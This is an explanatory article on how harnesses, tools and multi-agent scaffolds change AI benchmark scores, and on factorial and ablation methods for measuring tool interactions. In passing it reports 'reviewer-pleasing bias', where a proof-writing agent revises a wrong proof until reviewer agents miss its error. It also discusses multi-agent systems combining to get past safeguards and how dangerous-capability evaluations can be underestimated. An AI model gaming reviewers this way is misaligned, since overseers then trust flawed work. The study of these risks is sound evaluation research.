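Reasoning effort and the adapter look like substitutes. Going from low to max effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter. The reason may be that a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work the game out again at every move, so more effort per move would make up for the loss. This does not explain why low effort did worse than none. The ceiling also exaggerates the pattern, because scores of 98% with the adapter leave almost no room for improvement.

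The adapter runs cost less than the Standard harness runs at every effort level, so extra computation doesn't explain the adapter's advantage. At max effort, the adapter runs cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's engineers had seen a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

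OpenAI gives scores for only two of the four possible combinations of retained reasoning and compaction. Most of the gain could come from retained reasoning, or each setting's effect could depend on the other. There is some reason to expect an interaction, because compaction has less to summarise if the harness has already discarded the reasoning.

One could also say that the Standard harness lowers the model's performance, rather than that the adapter raises it. OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning in the conversation, both in training and in its products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every provider's model alike. Both positions are reasonable, but there is no score here for "the model alone", because a model needs some scaffold to play a game at all. The benefit of one scaffold can only be measured relative to another.

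People who quote such scores often omit the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8% score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra's lead is large either way, but the widely shared comparison adds 37 points to it that came with a change of scaffold.

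### A research team made of agents

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system that changes much more than memory. A coordinator agent agrees on a research question with the user, then divides the work among parallel workstreams, each with its own coordinator. The workstreams can use a literature search, an agent that writes and runs code, and Gemini Deep Think, a model for difficult reasoning. The agents share files and exchange messages. The software also enforces some rules. For example, the coding agent cannot mark its program as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it.

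Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%). Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%. The 29-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

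The comparison doesn't establish that the gain came from the parallel investigations, the compulsory reviews and the tools, which Zheng and colleagues credit. Epoch normally gives a model a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens, while the co-mathematician used its own tools and had up to 48 hours, with no limit on tokens or model calls. It could also call Deep Think, so the base model was not the only model contributing. A fairer baseline would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same budget for repeated attempts, with some way to choose among the answers.

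Trajectories are weaker evidence of what the parts did. On a separate set of 100 research problems, the system turned a question about geometric tilings into a logic puzzle and solved it with standard software, while the base model and Deep Think each attempted a much harder, purely theoretical solution. On another problem, the literature search found the exact statement of a theorem, while the other models tried to apply more general theorems whose conditions they could not match to the problem. In both cases a tool seems to have supplied a missing step. But these are selected examples, and a trajectory can't show what would have happened without the tool.

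The assembled system solved three FrontierMath problems that no previously tested system had solved, but failed two that at least one other system had solved.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open question from group theory, and several parts contributed to the resulting proof. One workstream was about to finish with a sharper conjecture instead of a proof when a reviewer agent noticed a method that could prove the conjecture. The workstream wrote up the argument, a reviewer found a gap in it, and Lackenby realised that he knew how to fill the gap. He later checked and generalised the completed proof. No controlled comparison shows that all of these contributions were necessary, but the record shows who supplied each step.

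The same reviews can also hide errors. If the writing agent cannot repair a flawed proof but must still satisfy the reviewers, repeated revision sometimes produces a proof that is still wrong but whose error the reviewers can no longer find. Zheng and colleagues call this *reviewer-pleasing bias* and report that it is relatively rare. Testing the writer or the reviewer alone would probably miss it, because it arises from the exchange between them.

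### From chemistry tools to a virtual laboratory

Scientists built some of the first well-known chains of this kind. In 2023, ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools, and Coscientist connected several instances of GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals, a code interpreter and a liquid-handling robot. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how Coscientist could start from a request as short as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", research a procedure and write code for the robot. A language model without tools cannot move liquid, so the capability is clearly joint, and it makes little sense to ask how much of it belongs to the robot.

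In the Virtual Lab, built by researchers at Stanford and the research institute Biohub, one language-model agent acts as principal investigator, others as specialists, and another as a critic. The researchers asked the agents to design *nanobodies*, small antibody-like proteins, that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to Stanford University (2025), the agents finished in only a few days, and the results appeared in *Nature* on July 29, 2025.

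In *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), AI agents started from four known nanobodies and considered mutations to them. ESM, a model of protein sequences, estimated whether each mutation was evolutionarily plausible. This helps to rule out proteins that would not hold together, but a plausible protein may still not fit the virus. AlphaFold-Multimer therefore predicted the structure of the promising candidates together with their target on the virus. Rosetta, a program for calculating molecular energies, then refined the structures and estimated how strongly they would bind. The system ranked the candidates by a weighted combination of the three scores and selected 92 designs.

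In the laboratory, bacteria produced more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins. The two that stood out were a mutant of the nanobody Nb21, which gained the ability to bind to two recent variants, JN.1 and KP.3, and a mutant of Ty1, which bound to JN.1 although the original Ty1 did not. These tests measured binding, and a nanobody that binds to a virus does not necessarily stop it from infecting cells.

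The experiment shows that the whole chain can produce working molecules, but it shows much less about the value of the team of agents. In comments on the preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, reviewers from the PREreview platform noted that the researchers had not compared their system with simpler alternatives, such as ChatGPT without the team structure, or measured how much each score contributed to the ranking. People had also corrected errors in the agents' code and prompted the system between stages, so people were also part of the system. Kim, Kwon and colleagues mention one partial comparison, in which groups of agents without specialist roles repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a strategy, but they give no scores.

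Testing the missing configurations would be expensive. Suppose the researchers made another 92 nanobodies without Rosetta and found no new binding. Even if Rosetta made no difference, two successes among the 184 designs would both fall in the first batch about a quarter of the time. Because successes are so rare, the laboratory would have to produce far more designs to show that Rosetta helped.

### Compute-equivalent gain

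Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. To make such gains comparable, Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how much more training compute a model would need to improve by the same amount without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it needs compute C′ to reach the same score, the *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C.

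For example, Toolformer was a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Its gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. Its translation did not improve significantly, even though it had a translation tool.

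Davidson and colleagues surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some matched more than 20 times. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures come from other papers, whose researchers may have chosen tests that favored their own techniques, and Davidson and colleagues place little confidence in any single estimate. It seems safer to conclude that cheap additions can improve a model as much as a great deal of extra training.

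It is tempting to multiply the gains, so that one technique worth 8 times the compute and another worth 8 times would together be worth 64. Whether this is right depends on how they combine. If a score rises by k points with every tenfold increase in training compute, a technique that adds Δ points has a gain of 10^(Δ/k). For two techniques,

10^(Δ₁/k) × 10^(Δ₂/k) = 10^((Δ₁ + Δ₂)/k).

Multiplying the gains is therefore the same as adding the points, just expressed in another unit, and it fails for the same reasons as the additive rule, such as overlap and ceilings.

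The exponent makes the failure worse, because a small overlap in points can remove much of the predicted joint gain. In one case that Davidson and colleagues analysed, 200 times more training compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points. An improved method for checking solutions raised it by 8 points, which is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8.3, times more training compute. Two unrelated techniques worth 8 points each would add 16 points, for a joint gain of about 69. If 4 of those points came from problems that either technique could solve, the pair would add only 12 points, and the joint gain would fall by almost two thirds, to 24.

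Actual combinations are just as hard to predict from single gains. Minerva was a Google model that combined extra training on scientific papers with majority voting among several answers. On a test of school mathematics, the training alone gave an estimated gain of 5, and adding voting raised it to 6. On MATH, a harder test, the estimates were 1,700 and 1,200,000. Voting multiplied the gain by 1.2 on the first test and by about 700 on the second. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, probably because the assumed relationship between compute and scores does not hold. They also have no result for voting without the extra training, so even here one of the four configurations is missing.

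AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, is an example with more steps. Its developers added six techniques one at a time to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. One technique seemed to lower the score from 7.7% to 6.8%, and the next raised it to 10.6%. Six techniques can be switched on or off in 64 configurations and added in 720 orders, but the developers reported only seven configurations, from a single order. The technique that seemed harmful might have helped if they had added it earlier or later.

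Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques aimed at the same task have diminishing returns, but they had too little data to test this. The measure also has no meaningful value where no amount of ordinary training would let the model do the task, so it is least useful for the most obvious examples of a new joint capability. For instance, no larger language model could have operated Coscientist's robot without a connection to it.

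### When the next model catches up

The benefit of a scaffold can disappear as models improve. In 2023, using results that other researchers had published the year before, Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved performance on many tests as much as increasing training compute more than 9 times. They found smaller gains when they used data from more recent models. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they answer, so users no longer need to prompt them to do so.

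FrontierMath may provide another example. The co-mathematician's 48% on Tier 4 was the highest score to date when Google reported it in May 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problem set in June and the models come from different companies. Still, the correction is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points, and a mathematician choosing between the two would want to know that the newer model scored higher than the assembled system.

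A scaffold can still be useful when the model improves, however. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's hidden games, compared with the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. (The public games are probably easier, since Sol scored higher on them in the official harness too.) Although the new model more than made up for the old model's lack of memory, the adapter still added at least 36 points to its score. Davidson and colleagues also argue that larger models often benefit more from added techniques, noting that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. A developer should therefore measure a scaffold's benefit again with each new model.

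### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

If harmless tools can design a useful protein together, they may also do something harmful together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that some systems are safe because they lack an ability, such as working outside one narrow field, planning far ahead or remembering what they did yesterday, and that another system may supply it. For example, a system that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that carries out syntheses could form an automated cycle of testing and improvement that can design dangerous compounds none of them could design alone. Evidence that each system is safe on its own would then not show that the combination is safe.

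Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of collective agents speculative. Their report includes case studies for its other risks but none for this one, and they knew of no example in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk. Their illustrations come from simpler systems, such as termites that together build a mound no single termite could build.

Coscientist and the Virtual Lab show that chains of specialised tools can do what the individual tools cannot. They give less support to the argument's claim about narrow systems, because in both chains a general-purpose language model did the planning and decided what to do with each result. A capable general model that gains access to specialised tools may therefore be a more realistic concern than a collection of narrow tools that organise themselves. Even so, an evaluator who tested that general model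 without the tools would underestimate what it could do.

Research has found that people can misuse combinations of models that are individually safe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, lists multi-agent risks as a separate category, which includes cascading failures and new security weaknesses.

### Which configuration to evaluate

An evaluator who wants to compare models has good reason to test them all in the same simple scaffold. A customer wants to know how the product performs with the settings its developer uses, and OpenAI recommends evaluations of that kind. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels the conditions for each. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on a third score, the highest that anyone with access to the model could reach with the tools available to them.

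Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023 that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities with the best available techniques and treat the result as a lower bound. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have reported 17.5%, although the same model could reach 98.0% at the same effort in a better configuration.

Enabling every tool does not reliably reveal a system's maximum capability, because interference between tools can make the full set weaker than a smaller one. Evaluators also cannot always list the tools in advance, because a model that can run code can create an unknown number of its own. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third scaffold, the model wrote tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and moving patrols.

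Some developers have allowed for future improvements with a safety buffer, which triggers protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy (since rewritten), which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. A buffer like this works when the model already succeeds occasionally and a better scaffold would make it succeed more often. However low the threshold, it gives no warning if the model always fails because it lacks one essential tool. An evaluator could look for such cases by supplying the missing step, such as the result an absent tool would have returned, and checking whether the model completes the rest of the task.

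Testing before release also can't cover tools that don't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor how customers use their models and restrict risky additions. Developers can do this when customers use the model through the developer's own service, but not when customers have downloaded it. Rules that apply only to very large training runs can also miss risky additions, because a tool can add a dangerous capability at a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

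As far as Hammond and colleagues knew, security tests of the most advanced models in early 2025 covered only individual systems. They recommend testing whether several agents can overcome safeguards that one agent cannot. Such tests are harder to arrange when the agents come from different companies, because each company may not know enough about the others' agents to measure what the agents do together.

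## Experiments that test every combination of tools

A *factorial experiment* tests every on/off combination of the chosen tools, which takes 2^k configurations for k tools. Two studies from 2026 ran all the combinations with language-model agents and published enough scores to recalculate the main interactions.

### What removing one tool at a time misses

*Ablation* needs fewer runs than testing every combination. It removes one component from the full system, repeats the test, and credits the component with the drop in score. This gives too little credit to components that overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which three agents return the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so ablation credits each agent with nothing, although removing all three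 would lose all 14 points. The Shapley value gives each agent a third of the points. Ablation gives too much credit when two tools work only as a pair, because removing either one loses the whole gain and each tool is credited with all of it.

Adding tools one at a time to the bare model makes such a pair look useless, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out. A researcher could also add each tool to the bare model and remove each from the full system. For two or three tools, this covers every configuration. For five tools it covers 12 of 32, and for ten it covers 22 of 1,024.

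Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an ablation result holds only for the configuration from which the component was removed. If retrieved documents help only after a summarizer has shortened them, removing the retriever from a system with a summarizer doesn't show how much the retriever would help in a system without one. Jarmak still thinks that a series of one-component comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about a system. That seems right for a developer who suspects that one part isn't helping, but these comparisons won't show which parts to combine.

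*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of component in a simple coding agent, first one at a time and then all together. The full set raised the scores of two models by 7.37 and 6.21 percentage points, although context compression and general-purpose subagents could lower the score when added alone. The study didn't test most of the 32 possible combinations, so it's unclear whether those two components helped or hurt the full system.

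A factorial experiment is more efficient than its 2^k configurations suggest, because every run contributes to the estimate for every tool. With three tools and 400 tasks in each of the eight configurations, a researcher can compare 1,600 runs that include a given tool with 1,600 that do not. If the same 3,200 runs were split evenly between the bare model and three single-tool configurations, each comparison would have only 800 runs on each side. Interactions are harder to measure because the standard error of an interaction between two tools is about twice that of a tool's average effect.

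Researchers can also run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. The simulator study ran 8 of the 16 combinations of four components. Its design separates each component's average effect from the pair interactions, but it can't distinguish some pair interactions from each other. The eight didn't include the combination that the average effects predicted would be best, so the researchers ran it separately.

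*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a larger experiment on five extensions to a coding agent, including subagents, a to-do list and a permission gate. It would test 16 of the 32 possible combinations, which is enough to measure the interaction between each pair of extensions separately, provided that no three extensions interact. If three did, their joint effect would look like an interaction between the other two.

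### Eight ways to equip a Lean translator

Lean 4 is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its compiler rejects malformed statements but accepts a well-formed statement that means something different from the textbook theorem. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate the statements of 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, without proving them. There were 100 theorems each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra.

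The model could have up to three tools. A drafting tool supplied a first translation from Herald, a smaller model trained for this job. Compiler feedback returned Lean's error messages so the model could correct its code. A search tool looked up names and definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and could also search the web. The general instructions stayed the same in every configuration, and only the list of tools changed.

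A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored its meaning at least 9 out of 10. Gemini accepted nearly everything that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the scores depend mostly on GPT-5.2's ratings of its own translations. A human Lean expert reviewed 138 of the accepted translations and would have rejected only 3. This is reassuring, but the expert could see the judges' scores and did not review any rejected translations.

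| Tools switched on | Compiled | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.25% | 19.75% |
| Drafting | 30.25% | 24.50% |
| Search | 45.50% | 33.00% |
| Drafting and search | 50.00% | 36.00% |
| Compiler | 91.50% | 61.25% |
| Compiler and drafting | 93.50% | 58.75% |
| Compiler and search | 87.25% | 62.00% |
| All | 89.50% | 60.50% |

Compiler feedback alone adds 41.5 points and search alone adds 13.25. If the gains were additive, the two tools together would reach 61.25 + 33.00 − 19.75 = 74.5%. If they fixed failures independently, the expected score would be

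1 − (0.3875 × 0.67)/0.8025 = 67.6%.

The actual score was 62.00%, less than a percentage point above the score with the compiler alone. The product rule, which suits steps in series, predicts an impossible 102%. The best-single rule comes closest, as expected when tools are substitutes.

The interaction term for the compiler and search is therefore −12.5 points with drafting off and −9.75 with drafting on. Zhang and colleagues report the average, −11.1. The average interaction between the compiler and drafting is −5.9. Search and drafting hardly interact, and the three-way interaction is only +2.75.

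Zhang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the average effects but not for the interactions. If all the runs are independent, each average interaction has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The −11.1 is more than three standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of an interaction. The −5.9 is less than two standard errors from zero, so drafting may not interact with the compiler.

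These results also show that a single comparison can be misleading. Removing search from the full system lowers performance by 1.75 points, while adding it to the bare model raises performance by 13.25. The average effect of search, +6.8 points, describes neither case well, because search adds an average of 12.4 points without the compiler and 1.2 with it.

A likely explanation is that search mostly supplies facts that the compiler would reveal anyway, since both tools draw on the same installed copy of Lean and Mathlib. Across the 384 theorems with complete logs, adding search to the compiler reduced compiler calls by 30%, from 1,496 to 1,050. With drafting also on, adding search reduced them from 1,374 to 1,008. The model probably used search to look up names and types that it would otherwise have learned from the compiler's error messages. The compiler also checks the whole statement,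 which search cannot do.

The model made 1,726 searches and avoided only 446 compiler calls, so whether search saves money depends on the price of a search. When the compiler was on, search also lowered the compilation rate by about 4 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues do not explain. By that measure, search interferes with the compiler, although the share of faithful translations barely changed.

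A ceiling on scores could produce the same results as overlap between the tools. With all three tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reached 65.5%, not far above GPT-5.2. Suppose no configuration could translate the remaining theorems successfully, perhaps because the judges would reject every translation of them. The rule of independent failures, with a ceiling of 65.5%, would then predict 62.5% for the compiler and search together, almost exactly the observed score. The drop in compiler calls is evidence for overlap, since a ceiling would not explain why the model needed the compiler less. But the scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from overlap and how much from a ceiling.

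Zhang and colleagues think the three models' similar scores confirm that compiler feedback matters most, whatever the model. But they tested the other two models only without tools and with all three tools, so those results can't show which tool mattered most.

The configuration without tools gives the model a single attempt, whereas every other configuration lets it work in a loop of up to 24 steps, so the first tool's gain may include some benefit from the loop. This doesn't undermine the main result of −9.75, which comes from four configurations that all include drafting and therefore the loop.

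Drafting may have had a small effect partly because the model didn't use it much. With everything switched on, the model requested only 112 drafts for 384 theorems. Jarmak describes a similar problem in a benchmark for coding agents, where an agent worked on one task for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Jarmak recommends excluding such tasks from the comparison, under a rule set before anyone sees the results.

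### Thirty-two sets of instructions

Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components, which he calls Planning, Tool Use, Memory, Structured Reasoning and Reflection. Each component is a block of text in the prompt. Planning is an instruction to plan before each action, Reflection is an instruction to assess progress after each observation, and Memory is an instruction to keep track of facts, without any external storage. Only Tool Use gives the model new actions, such as searching for a page.

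The main test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each answer gets an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures how closely its words match the reference answer. Liu gave 100 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and allowed it four steps per question. In the first sweep, Tool Use alone scored 0.284, the highest of any configuration, and all five components together scored 0.210.

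A sweep like this tends to overstate how well the best configuration performs. Liu therefore repeated the most important configurations with ten different random seeds. Tool Use alone averaged 0.233, lower than in the sweep, and all five components together averaged 0.177. Tool Use alone did better in eight of the ten runs, and the difference has a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.102. Adding the other four components reduced the average score by 24%. Liu reports this as a 32% degradation, which is the difference as a share of the lower score.

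The repeated runs are much better evidence than the original sweep:

| Configuration | One seed | Mean of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool Use, Structured Reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool Use, Reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tool Use, Structured Reasoning, Reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| All except Memory | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

For this model and these questions, of the four components Liu added to Tool Use, only Reflection clearly lowered the average score by itself (p = 0.008). The losses from adding Planning, Memory or Structured Reasoning alone were small enough to be due to chance, but adding Planning and Structured Reasoning together reduced the score to 0.181.

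On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best configuration was instead Tool Use with Structured Reasoning and Reflection, which solved 43% of the problems. Tool Use alone solved 22%, and all five components together solved 24%. Most of the interference seems to come from Planning. Tool Use, Memory, Structured Reasoning and Reflection together solved 42%, and adding Planning reduced this to 24%, possibly because the model could write only 256 tokens per step and a plan would have left less room for the calculation. Liu tested this with only one seed, but a loss of 18 percentage points on 100 problems is larger than chance would usually produce.

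Reflection also had the opposite effect in a larger model. On HotpotQA, adding it to Tool Use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 in the first sweep but raised the 70B version's score from 0.369 to 0.441. Over ten seeds, the 8B model still lost 0.040. The 70B gain was measured with only one seed. With all five components, the 70B model scored 0.372, which is not statistically significantly lower than the best configuration's score (p = 0.13).

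On Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences nearly disappeared. Liu reports scores between 0.395 and 0.398 for configurations with one to five components. Tool Use alone scored 0.396, and all five together scored 0.398. He suggests that more capable models reach a point where extra components neither help nor harm. The results fit that explanation, but Haiku may instead have failed to follow the added instructions or already worked the way they described.

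Liu emphasises that in all six combinations of model and benchmark, some smaller configuration matched or beat the full set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if all 32 configurations were equally good, noise would put one of the 31 smaller ones on top nearly every time. The repeated comparison between Tool Use and all five components is far more informative.

**Shapley values.** On HotpotQA with the 8B model, Tool Use has a Shapley value of +0.177, Structured Reasoning +0.028, Reflection +0.004, Memory −0.016 and Planning −0.029. On GSM8K, Tool Use is again highest at +0.194 and Planning lowest at −0.057, but Reflection rises to +0.065. The Tool Use values are large partly because its block also contains the command for submitting an answer. Agents without the block had no instructions for finishing, and their HotpotQA scores ranged from 0 to 0.099.

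This also affects Liu's statistical model of the 32 HotpotQA scores. An additive model, with one fixed effect for each component, explains 91.6% of the variance. Adding ten terms for the pairs raises this to 93.7% but makes predictions worse. When Liu fitted each model to 31 configurations and predicted the score of the one left out, R² was 0.872 for the additive model and 0.748 for the pairwise model. He concludes that developers can predict interference from the components' separate effects.

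However, whether Tool Use is on explains 86% of the variance by itself. The additive model explains only about two fifths of the remaining 14%, which is the part that matters to a developer who has already decided to include tools. The model can therefore fit well overall even if there are large interactions among the other four components.

Liu believes he has found such interactions, including sign reversals, where a component hurts in one configuration and helps in another. In the first sweep, adding Structured Reasoning to Tool Use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to Tool Use, Planning and Reflection raised the score by 0.094, from 0.160 to 0.254. However, the configuration with all four components averaged only 0.170 over ten seeds, which is 0.010 above the single-seed score without Structured Reasoning.

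Many of the other reversals may be noise too. Liu counts 183 violations of diminishing returns among 325 comparisons, or 56%. If the effects were exactly additive, measurement error alone would produce violations about half the time. None of the 20 largest violations is significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The additive model probably predicts better because 100 questions and one seed are too few to estimate ten pair interactions, so its better predictions don't show that the interactions are absent.

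**The three-way interaction.** The largest interaction in the first sweep involves Tool Use, Structured Reasoning and Reflection. When Tool Use is on, Structured Reasoning and Reflection each lower the score by about 0.07, but together they lower it by only 0.013. Their interaction is

0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126.

Without Tool Use, the interaction between the other two components is −0.048. Liu reports a three-way interaction of +0.175 (interval 0.004 to 0.352), which is their interaction with Tool Use minus their interaction without it. It is positive because adding both components to Tool Use does less harm than their separate effects would predict. All three together still score lower than Tool Use alone, so a developer gains nothing from this synergy.

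The three-way interaction also looks weaker in the other results. With the ten-seed averages, the +0.126 falls to +0.045, which would roughly halve the interaction if the other values stayed the same. The interaction is about +0.01 on GSM8K and −0.054 on HotpotQA with the 70B scores. Liu rightly calls the finding exploratory.

### Better models in each role

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CapaBench, a factorial benchmark that divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Every part stays on, running either on a weak default model, Llama 3 8B, or on a model under test. Comparing the 16 combinations shows which part benefits most from a better model.

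Which component contributes most depends on the task. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, action had the largest Shapley value in mathematics (0.442), while reasoning had the largest in operating-system tasks (0.458). In algebra, the default agent solved 21.6% of problems. Using Claude only for planning gave 18.4%, a difference that could be chance. A better planner therefore did not help while the weak model still had to carry out the plan. Using Claude for action as well raised the score to 63.2%, and using it for reasoning too raised it to 78.0%.

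Yang and colleagues then built an agent that used the model with the highest Shapley value in each of the four roles. It beat every single-model agent in four of the seven task groups and tied with the best one in two. In the seventh, mathematics, it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5 32B scored when it filled all four roles. Yang and colleagues had measured each model's contribution alongside Llama 3 8B, and a model that works well with Llama won't necessarily work well with the models chosen for the other roles.

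The ratings for reflection also depended heavily on the default model. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default in a robot-cooperation test, 92% of the pairs of models kept their order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

With more tools, researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of configurations. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) needs about 130 runs for eight tools instead of 256. But it scores each answer by its similarity to the answer produced with all tools switched on, so if that answer is wrong, a tool gets credit for reproducing the mistake. Horovicz also notes that the method does not measure synergy between tools.

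These studies mostly used models that are now old or small. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6) in three scaffolds. It changed tools, skills (written guides to a type of task) and memory one at a time, so its results cannot show how tools interact with memory. But it repeated each change in more than one scaffold, which shows whether a change's effect depends on the scaffold.

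The effect of a component often depends on the scaffold. Removing the tool descriptions lowered accuracy in three of four tests with the ZeroClaw scaffold and raised it in three of four with OpenCode. Keeping memory between attempts helped Qwen on mathematics problems in OpenCode but hurt it in ZeroClaw and OpenClaw. However, the scaffolds store and retrieve memories differently, so "memory" is not the same component in each.

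Average scores do not show some of the changes. On 198 difficult science questions, Qwen correctly answered 8 to 13 questions with each scaffold that it had missed without one, but missed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between attempts, but the losses exceeded the gains with every scaffold. When Zhou and colleagues removed Kimi's tools in OpenCode, the number of correct attempts on 30 competition problems rose from 104 to 116 out of 120. Yet Kimi had solved all 30 problems at least once with the tools, and only 29 without them. A developer who can check answers and try again might therefore prefer to keep the tools, despite the lower average.

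### Overlap, crowding and enabling

Overlap is the best supported of the mechanisms that could explain these interactions. In the Lean experiment, search and the compiler had a known common source, and the model used one of them less when it also had the other. A researcher could test for overlap further by checking whether the compiler alone solves each theorem that search solves. This would also help to distinguish overlap from a ceiling.

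Another problem is crowding, since every tool takes up space in the prompt even if the model never uses it. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro operating desktop software. The prompt normally listed only the tools relevant to the current application. Listing all 158 tools lowered accuracy on tasks where tools help from 24.9% to 18.0%, and the model used tools less often. The model still had all the relevant tools, so the loss must come from the longer prompt or from having more tools to choose from.

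Liu also proposes crowding as an explanation for his results, but says he has not confirmed a mechanism. He tried to rule out prompt length as the cause by replacing the components with meaningless text of the same length. Scores fell to about 0.03, which he takes as evidence that content matters more than length. But the bare model scored only 0.047, so the padded prompts had probably lost Tool Use along with the other components. A better control would keep Tool Use and add the padding to it. If the score then fell as much as it does with the real components, length would be the likely cause, and if it stayed the same, the cause would be the instructions themselves.

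Enabling, where one component makes another useful, has the weakest support in controlled experiments, although demonstrations such as the chemistry robot clearly show that it can happen. Liu's three-way interaction is too uncertain to establish it. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more promising case with a recent model, GPT-5.4. The paper studies programs that automatically rewrite an agent's scaffold, and tests some of the changes separately and together. In one case, the original agent solved 69.9% of a set of coding tasks. One change alone lowered this to 69.1% and another to 68.0%, but both together raised it to 72.6%. The additive rule predicts 67.2% for the pair, so the interaction is +5.4 points.

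The result comes from eight runs through the tasks, so it is more reliable than most of Liu's single-seed scores. But an automated search had picked this agent as its best version, so luck may have inflated its 72.6% score. Wang and colleagues also found that combining changes could alter their value, so a single favourable pair is weak evidence about how often enabling occurs.

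## Predicting a combination that has not been tested

A developer with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible configurations. Running each one on 400 tasks, as in the Lean experiment, would take 409,600 runs. But ten tools form only 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so if larger groups rarely have effects that their pairs don't, most of those runs are unnecessary. Developers can avoid them with methods ranging from a few well-chosen tests to formulas that predict a score without running the system.

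### Six tests that cover every pair

Often an engineer only needs to know whether some combination of settings breaks a program. A *covering array* is a list of configurations that includes every on/off combination of every pair of options: both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Six configurations are enough to cover every pair among ten tools.

| Configuration | Tools switched on |
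|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

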